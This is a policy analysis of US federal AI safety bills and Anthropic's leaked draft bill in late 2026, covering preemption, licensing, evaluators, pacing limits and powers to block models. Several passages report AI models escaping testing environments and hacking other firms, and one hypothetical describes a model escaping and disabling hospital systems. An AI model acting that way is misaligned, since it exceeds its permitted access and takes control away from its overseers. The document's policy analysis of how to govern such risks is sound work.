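The draft would have given states some protections and taken away others. It required audits twice a year, which SB 53 does not, and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. But it gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, longer than New York and Illinois allow. For three years, it would also have stopped states from passing stricter rules on development, probably including pacing limits like those in California's SB 27.

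A year earlier, Trahan had called the ten-year moratorium an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry", but she had also said that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. Her main complaint had been that Republicans offered no federal rules in return. The new draft included such rules, so her position changed less than the quotation suggests.

The draft still drew objections from people in both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. His group had launched advertisements in Trahan's home state that week. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its federal duties were too weak to justify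 overriding the states. The industry group NetChoice supported the effort but disliked the "aggressive auditing regime". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from labor groups as well.

### One national rule or many state laws

Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI is interstate commerce. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rules for the whole country, which Thierer calls the "Sacramento Effect". Kratsios argued that 50 sets of rules would favor big technology companies, since start-ups cannot afford the lawyers. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the 2026 draft, warned that a patchwork of state laws would put the country behind China. Supporters also point out that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still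 apply to AI. Some Democrats partly agree. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed a broad AI law in 2024, supported a moratorium of two to four years.

The argument about start-ups is weak when applied to frontier safety laws, because SB 53's main duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The patchwork of state laws is also smaller than the usual figure of 1,000 state bills suggests, because most bills fail. Reason put the number of state AI laws in force in July 2025 at nearly 100. The interstate commerce argument is stronger, since California's rules on training a model affect people in Texas who had no vote on them.

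Defenders of state laws reply that the alternative has usually been no law. Carson noted that states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled on technology. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, opposed preempting the states "while we twiddle our thumbs here in Congress", though she thought Newsom had been right to veto some of California's AI bills. Lichfield reversed Thierer's phrase, arguing that 50 states trying different rules would teach Congress more than a pause.

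The two sides also disagree about whether a freeze would push Congress to act. Obernolte said that nobody wanted it to last ten years and that it would get everyone to negotiate. Trahan thought it would remove the urgency. Her prediction seems more likely if the freeze imposes no federal duties, because companies already free of state laws would have little reason to want a federal law.

The precedents Thierer himself cites support her argument. Congress first passed the internet tax moratorium for three years (Cruz wrongly told his committee it was ten), then kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. A limit on federal rules for private human spaceflight dates from 2004 and is now due to expire in 2028. The 2026 draft would have put more pressure on Congress to renew the freeze, because CAISI's authority would have expired after three years along with it.

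### Why the later bills leave stronger state laws alone

The leading frontier AI bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. They include the FRONTIER Act, which took up the draft's federal duties on developers. Under these bills, federal law would set a minimum, so if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could still require a report within 72 hours.

The earlier defeats probably explain much of this change. Outside a budget bill, supporters of preemption need Democratic votes in the Senate and must also persuade Republicans whose governors want to keep their powers. The states also had more to lose than in May 2025, when the House passed its moratorium. No state had a frontier safety law in force then, so the moratorium would mostly have blocked future rules for frontier models. By October 2026 three states had enacted such laws, and a federal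 bill that displaced them would have had to offer at least as much protection to win over their supporters.

A federal minimum gives companies less certainty than they asked for in 2025. Companies may tolerate this while the three state laws remain similar, but a California law limiting the pace of AI research would give developers a much stronger reason to ask Congress for preemption again.

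## The bills before the US Congress in late 2026

The Senate roadmap of May 2024 did not include licensing, the power to halt a model or a pause in development. By early December 2026, members of Congress had written bills that included licensing, the power to halt a model and limits on how fast AI may advance. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had proposed a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Each of the eight options on the scale from published safety plans to a ban therefore had a backer in Congress, and at least six had reached the drafting stage, but Congress had enacted none of them.

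According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the Energy Department in charge instead. Sanders's proposal would stop development rather than supervise it.

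| Matter | FRONTIER | SAFE | MONITOR | Risk Evaluation Act | Sanders proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) led the July version with her | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sanders (I) |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for the biggest spenders | Frontier developers; threshold unconfirmed | Developers of advanced models; threshold unconfirmed | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Unconfirmed |
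| Who tests | Private organizations with a federal license | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organizations | Energy Department | Unconfirmed |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department, in the revised version | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing | The law itself would stop development |
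| Penalties | Unconfirmed | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm | Unconfirmed | At least $1 million a day | Unconfirmed |
| Stronger state laws | Remain, in the revised version | Remain | Remain | Remain | Unconfirmed |
| Start | Main duties after one year | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Unconfirmed | Testing program within 90 days | Unconfirmed |

FRONTIER's thresholds and dates are those of the July version, which Trahan has since revised.

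### FRONTIER: licenses for the testers

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026. In the July text, a developer's duties depend on its size. A "large" developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and over the past three years has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

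A company counts as large only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion in three years but earned only $40 million would not qualify, however capable its models were. California's AB 1 would close this kind of gap by using only a research spending test.

Large developers would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they did. Very large ones would also need an assessment of whether their plan and practices were good enough. This assessment matters because a company can pass an audit by following a weak plan.

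Only an independent verification organization with a federal license could carry out these assessments. The organization would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give it a good reason to report safety problems.

The bill's definition of "good enough" is less demanding. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million, so a developer that could credibly predict $10 billion in benefits would pass easily. The test gives no guidance on how to value a loss such as human extinction, and developers could use optimistic sales forecasts to pass it.

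FRONTIER requires developers to report more incidents than the state laws do. It lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted if the models involved were above the compute threshold.

Under the July text, the regulator could raise that threshold and the financial ones, but not lower them. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Lifland and colleagues found a similar weakness in California's SB 27, and it would be more serious in FRONTIER because its threshold is ten times as high.

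Hashim and colleagues call FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three Commerce Department bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would set minimum requirements for safety plans, but not for the models themselves.

The bill's effect on state law has changed twice. The June draft would have displaced state laws on developing AI models. The July bill kept a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It left child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan credits this change to feedback from groups such as Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group that now supports the bill. The later revision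 leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues report that the two members are still talking.

### SAFE: government testers and limits on growth

Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19. They released the text as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

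SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. A check only before release would have come too late for the models that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them at the time. Even a check before internal use might have come too late, because a model can cause damage during the tests meant to show whether it is safe. The bill's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the evaluators could also supervise those tests.

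Unlike many private auditors, government evaluators would not depend on fees from the company they evaluate. But AI companies pay much more than federal agencies, so the government may struggle to hire people who understand the models. The EU's AI Office has already had trouble with staffing. Some of the people the US government does hire may also hope to work for the companies later.

Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes this emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises companies due process. Companies will probably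 want details of that process, because the president can fire the secretary, who could face pressure to spare a favored company or punish a critic.

#### Liability

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under older law, a company can sue a person who uses a model to break into its network, but if a model breaks in during a test without being asked to, the company would usually have to show that the developer had been careless. That could be hard when most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

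How much SAFE would help the victim depends on whether the victim must still prove carelessness, which is unconfirmed. If not, developers would have to pay damages even when they had followed every rule, and insurers would have a reason to examine developers' precautions. This might improve safety at companies the evaluators had missed. It would do less about the worst catastrophes, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

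#### Limits on growth

Hashim and colleagues, writing a few days before California's SB 27, describe SAFE as the first bill to deal directly with pacing and with AI that improves itself. It would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also make them maintain a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

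Inputs are easier to limit than capabilities because inspectors can count chips and computing time. But a limit on computation alone may allow faster progress than it appears to. If a company could only double its training computation each year, but better methods also tripled the effect of each unit of computation every year, its effective computation would grow sixfold a year. After two years it would have grown 36-fold, although inspectors would see only a fourfold increase. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but CAISI would need a measure that everyone accepted and that developers could not easily game.

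The phrase "specify and adhere to" also suggests that companies would propose their own limits. CAISI would need the power to reject limits that are too loose. Otherwise, a developer could set one that allows all the growth it had already planned.

Under SAFE, CAISI could adjust the limits as the technology changed, but it could also decide not to set any, so pacing would depend heavily on who was president. California's SB 27 leaves less to officials, because the legislature would set the first limits itself.

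#### The 18-month delay

The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, most of it would take effect on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before Trump's term ends.

Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI would have to write standards and find evaluators. Late standards have already held up some of the EU's rules. Congress could shorten the wait by putting the simpler duties into force first, such as incident reporting, which the three state laws already require. FRONTIER's July text gives the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and large developers a year to publish their plans.

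#### The objection about open-weight models

Critics object that SAFE would end open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify them. If the secretary orders a developer to halt a model, the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. It also cannot stop people from removing the safeguards, yet it might be liable for what the modified copies do. A cautious company would therefore keep its weights private.

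Supporters can reply that none of the powers Hashim and colleagues describe forbids publishing weights, and that the bill targets frontier models, so developers could keep releasing smaller open models. This answers the broadest version of the objection, but it is less convincing for the most capable models, because developers cannot reliably stop others from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. If evaluators tested whether safeguards could be removed this way, a capable open model might never pass.

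Supporters may accept this result, since a mistake with an open model cannot be undone. But the law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of an equally capable model, and American users might then switch to it. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting developers from liability for changes others make to their models. It is unconfirmed whether the discussion draft already does this.

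### Licensing returns, and a bill that comes close to it

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, reviving the idea of licensing, which Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley favored in 2023.

Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Unlike such arrangements, which a president can drop at any time, a law would also bind the next administration.

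Like FRONTIER, MONITOR relies on private verification organizations for its tests. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised a different arrangement in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calling putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. SAFE's evaluators would be closer to that idea than the private testers, unless those testers also worked on the companies' premises.

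MONITOR and SAFE could both keep a dangerous model off the market. MONITOR would block a model's release until someone approved it, while SAFE would presumably let a company release a model that had met the standards unless the secretary stepped in. MONITOR's licensing is therefore safer if the regulator is overworked or timid, but it also costs companies more because they can't release their models while they wait for approval. SAFE would do more about models that companies use only internally.

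The Risk Evaluation Act comes close to licensing but does not give officials a veto. Developers could not release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless they took part in the Energy Department's testing program and handed over information such as the model's code and weights on request. The bill does not require the model to pass, so a company could still release one that did badly, though the department would know about the danger and could report it to Congress.

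The department would have about a year to propose permanent rules, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also mentions nationalization, which the later bills do not emphasize, as something the department might consider in response to superintelligence.

Choosing the Energy Department makes some sense, because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and knows how to do classified tests. The Commerce Department has CAISI, which already works with the companies. Neither department has run anything like the system these bills propose.

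Sanders's proposal is the most drastic of the five. It would pause AI development, then ban superintelligence permanently. In December 2025 he had called only for a halt to building new data centers, which would have restricted one of the inputs to AI rather than the research itself. The new proposal's legal details are unconfirmed. The ban would need a definition of superintelligence that a court can apply before anyone has built it. Sobel's bill in Britain lists dangerous skills for this purpose. The pause would need a condition for ending it, because without one it would become a ban on every better model.

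### What changed after June 2025

On June 25, 2025, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians". It was probably the first time a House committee had discussed superintelligence at length. The witnesses included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about the danger of any country, including the United States, losing control of a superintelligent system. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on a bill to make artificial general intelligence follow human values and the law.

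Krishnamoorthi had described a goal, while the bills of late 2026 set out ways to reach one, such as thresholds, testers and blocking orders. The committee could not have written such a bill, because the House had given it no power to approve legislation. Only some of the events in the 17 months between that hearing and SAFE demonstrably led members to write or support a bill.

The best evidence concerns Trahan. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that she supported the June draft because of the announcement that Anthropic's Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, as LawAI reported. Politicians often leave out some of their reasons, but the dates fit her account, and she had fiercely opposed the moratorium a year earlier. Her stated reason concerned what a model could do, and she gave it before the accidents of that summer.

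Those accidents explain less about FRONTIER than its sponsors' speeches suggest. When the bill appeared on July 23, Erin Houchin noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. But the bill came from the draft published seven weeks earlier, on June 4. *Congress moves at tech pace* called that fast for Congress on any subject. As Kingdon would have expected, the incident helped the sponsors promote a bill that had already been drafted.

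The OpenAI hack may have prompted a narrower bill. On the same day, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a House bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. A single-purpose bill can be ready within days, but its sponsors could also have had the idea before the hack. A draft from before the hack would settle the question.

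The evidence that the incidents prompted the bill is stronger for SAFE, which came four months later. Jacobs complained that companies were regulating themselves even as their models escaped from tests and hacked other firms, and Beyer cited both the incidents and a growing number of warnings from experts. The bill also covers internal use and unintended harm, which fits this explanation, though the sponsors might have wanted those rules even without the incidents.

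The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop new models by themselves. The office of Rep. Whitesides says the bill "responds directly" to "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill would provide some of the measurements such an effort would need. SAFE would add the power to impose limits, but its sponsors' release does not mention the employees' statement.

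Public opinion is harder to connect to any particular bill. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll by their own publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The poll came out in the same week as SAFE and MONITOR, too late to have shaped either bill. Earlier polls may have mattered, and members also hear from voters in other ways. Members' requests for hearings on AI show that they were worried, but not whether voters, incidents or colleagues had caused the worry.

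Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January, in the midterm elections on November 3. SAFE's outline came out 16 days later, but it was probably well under way before the election, because three offices, one of them Republican, had to agree on it. The result may have affected FRONTIER more. Trahan had needed Obernolte's support while Republicans controlled the House, and including preemption was part of getting it. With a Democratic majority on the way, she could publish a version without preemption and see whether he would follow. This explanation is a guess, since negotiations before the election could also explain the change.

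Outside groups had been asking for much of what the later bills contain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published on September 14, described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state laws. Two days later, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

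SAFE meets all three requests, while FRONTIER meets the second and third. This overlap may show the coalition's influence, or the coalition may only have asked for what sympathetic members already wanted, as Hall and Deardorff would expect. Finding out who helped draft SAFE would be a better test. Beyer said the sponsors were taking advice from experts and safety leaders, but didn't name them.

### How far the bills have moved

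Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September, according to Bullis (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) counted 11 that had cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor.

It is unclear whether FRONTIER was among the 11. Saxena's summary mentions a measure on transparency, incident reports and outside audits, which resembles FRONTIER. However, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral. The House also referred it to the Science Committee, whose chair could also delay it.

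Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a bill within about a week, and this may be the Senate draft that Stan described. In December, Hashim and colleagues did not include such a bill among the three serious ones, and they called SAFE the only bipartisan bill at the time. The negotiators had evidently not yet reached an agreement that changed the set of serious bills. Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged much weaker than FRONTIER.

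| Proposal | Stage reached by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER | July version introduced and sent to committee; revised version published |
| SAFE | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR | Introduced |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced |
| Sanders proposal | Proposed; bill text unconfirmed |

All of these bills have little time left to pass, because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The deadline matters more for any of the 11 bills that were waiting for a floor vote than for SAFE, which is little affected because its sponsors have not yet introduced it. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who called the situation "a four-alarm fire", had backed FRONTIER in July because he wanted a bill that could pass this Congress.

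From January, Democrats will control which bills get hearings and floor time, but they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump's signature. A bill that leaves state laws alone is easier for Democrats to support, but it lacks what many Republicans and AI companies most wanted. Maloy's support for SAFE shows that members of both parties can agree on strict rules without preemption, at least in a draft. She said she liked that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

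Congressional committees have also been spending time on the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. In the first week of December, members of both chambers questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it. The Senate Banking Committee plans to question the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on December 17, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas under the Democrats. The affair could help the frontier bills by making members less willing to trust the industry. But it could also shift the debate back to China, as happened at Schumer's forums, and weaken confidence in the Commerce Department, which three of the bills would put in charge.

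### The dispute over a Senate AI committee

Senators are also arguing about whether to create a new committee on AI. Responsibility for AI is now divided among several committees, including Commerce, Judiciary and Armed Services. Their chairs control hearings and votes and rarely like to give up power, so they might care about the outcome. The positions of individual senators are unconfirmed.

A new committee could take one of two forms. The Senate could let it hold hearings and write reports but not approve bills, like the House committee that discussed superintelligence in 2025. Existing chairs would lose little power, and members could build expertise, but a bill such as MONITOR would still have to go through an existing committee. If the Senate gave the new committee power over legislation, supporters of a frontier AI bill would have one chair to persuade instead of several, but they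 couldn't take the bill to another committee if that chair opposed it.

If the Senate created the committee before Democrats take control in January, Republicans would choose its first chair, who would hold the post for only a few weeks. But the terms Republicans wrote, particularly the committee's powers and subjects, could last longer. Democrats therefore have a reason to wait and write the terms themselves. They may also need a new committee less than they did, since Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, would normally replace him, and she helped lead the effort to remove the state-law moratorium in 2025.

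## Anthropic's draft bill and other proposals brought to Congress from outside

Companies, campaign groups and think tanks often give members of Congress ideas for bills, and sometimes the text. The public seldom sees this happen, but on October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices.

Anthropic had published the ideas behind the bill in June as its Advanced AI Framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted Congress to require testing for the most serious risks, which President Trump's executive order had not done. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers then asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company shared a draft with a few offices already working on the subject. *Anthropic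 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement.

### How the draft would work

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess frontier developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

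To block the model, the department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order and prove that the danger was foreseeable, imminent and very large, meaning more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

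The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's frontier AI bills, objected that the text does not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had listed only the harm an order would cause.

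The draft would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a company called Calderwick is testing a model that escapes onto the internet and disables the scheduling systems of 30 hospitals. The damage comes to $700 million, and treatment delays seriously injure 20 patients. Calderwick takes the model offline, says it has fixed the fault and plans to release the model in four months. On March 1, an evaluator concludes that another escape is likely and would do about as much harm.

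An escape is one of the listed causes. But the court could not block the release, because $700 million and 20 injuries are each below the limits and the draft does not add them together.

If the evaluator instead expected $1.5 billion in damage, it would have to tell the Commerce Department by March 4, and the department could go to court. Calderwick could then argue that a release four months away is not an imminent danger. The department would have a better case if it waited until the week of the release, but it would then have very little time to win before the release.

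Some large losses would fall outside the test. If several banks used the same model and it made a trading error that cost them $5 billion, the court could do nothing, because no weapon, attack or escape was involved. Mowshowitz argues that both limits are too high, citing the break-in at Hugging Face, which was probably well below them.

### How the draft differs from the framework

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). This is only partly true, because the framework (Anthropic, 2026) offered several options on some points and the draft generally used the milder ones.

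| Matter | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying evaluators | Government or pooled funding suggested | Developer may pay |
| Evaluators' quality | Publish standards, explore licensing, rate evaluators | Registration, with no standards or license |
| Who stops a model | An agency directly, or a court at its request | A court only |
| Grounds for stopping it | A significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An imminent risk above the damage limits |
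| State laws | Preempted only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The draft differs most clearly from the framework in how it treats evaluators. The framework warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

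Anthropic had a particular reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's evidence before it acts. Earlier in 2026, the department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. LawAI called this a de facto licensing regime. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious administration.

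Cimino gave a different reason for including preemption. Some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit state or federal regulation, so Anthropic may have included the clause to gain their support. That would explain the preemption clause but not the lack of standards for evaluators.

### What shared clauses can prove

The draft has something in common with each of the main bills, but similar clauses often do different work.

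| Matter | SB 53 | FRONTIER | SAFE | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Private organizations with a federal license | Government evaluators inside companies | Registered private evaluators |
| Who can block a model | Nobody | Commerce Department, in the revised version | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the department asks |
| $1 billion or 50 people | Defines the risks developers must plan for | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Limits the power to block |
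| State laws | Not applicable | Partly preempted in July; stronger ones remain in the revised version | Stronger ones remain | Partly preempted |

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken its damage thresholds directly from California law. In SB 53, those thresholds determine which dangers developers must prepare for, so a high threshold means less paperwork about smaller risks. In Anthropic's draft, the same threshold could leave the government unable to stop a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

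Another federal bill could use these figures without getting them from Anthropic, because it and Anthropic's draft could both have copied California's SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that the company and many other developers already followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills resembling industry practice had become law while the strictest had failed. A company can therefore influence a law through its voluntary practices, without drafting any of the text.

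Obernolte and Trahan could not have copied Anthropic's published framework, because they published the draft that became FRONTIER on June 4, several days before Anthropic released it. They might have heard the ideas privately, but existing state laws are a simpler explanation, since FPF found that the draft's requirements for safety plans closely tracked them. Democratic state legislators from across the country also share and adapt bill language in a private chat group called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

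An unusual clause shared with a later bill would be better evidence that the bill drew on Anthropic's draft. If the bill directed judges to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available, the draft would be a likely source. The shared wording would still not show whether Anthropic had persuaded a member or supplied text to one who already agreed.

Companies can also influence a bill in ways that its text doesn't show. In September, Gold reported that a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, was seen as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In October, Newsquawk (2026), citing the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If that is right, the company had more effect on this bill than on any that resembles its own draft. The one-line report does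 not explain the disagreements, so Anthropic may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

### The charge that it is weaker than FRONTIER

Safety advocates reacted badly to the leak, and Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim argued that it was much weaker than FRONTIER, mainly because it did not require evaluators to have a license and made it very hard to block dangerous models. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted as well, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did think the draft was better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

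Hashim went further and suggested that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it was under existing law. That depends on whether any other federal agency could still suspend a model under the draft. TechSpot reported that none could, but Cimino replied that the draft did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, which the Commerce Department had already used against Fable. If Cimino is right, the strongest existing federal power would remain, but state courts would still lose their power.

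Anthropic admitted that the preemption clause was "not precise enough", and Cimino promised to revise it so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage limits. He defended the role of the courts, comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

Mowshowitz answered that workplace law can be faster than this comparison suggests, because a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted the same for AI, with the model withdrawn before the case is argued. Anthropic's own framework had included similar provisional measures, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. The framework's compromise seems better than the draft's, because it would protect a company from a long and unjustified ban without making the public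 wait for a judge.

The critics are right about evaluators and blocking, and these two issues matter more than the draft's improvements. A good containment rule is worth less if the developer can choose a lenient evaluator to check compliance. But Anthropic's fear of political abuse is also reasonable, and it applies equally to SAFE and the revised version of FRONTIER.

In December, Amodei said that the team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He conceded that the text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He now wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. The leak had therefore changed the company's public position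 within two months, which is an argument for publishing such drafts from the start.

### Outlines and pledges from company leaders

In late November, before that apology, Amodei had published a stricter proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the most advanced models. Under the speed limits, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

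The October draft had no pacing limits. Cimino said the idea was so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could be put into legal language. California's SB 27 put it into legal language in December, although the length of the delay was still blank.

Because he offered an outline rather than a draft, Amodei could call for embedded evaluators without saying who would pay them or what would happen when they objected. The October draft had failed on details like these. But an outline also leaves more decisions to legislators. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for the outline outside Anthropic.

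Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September. He agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a company's preferred wording, but it is a weaker objection to the policy itself, because a leading company would normally lose more than its rivals from a limit on new models.

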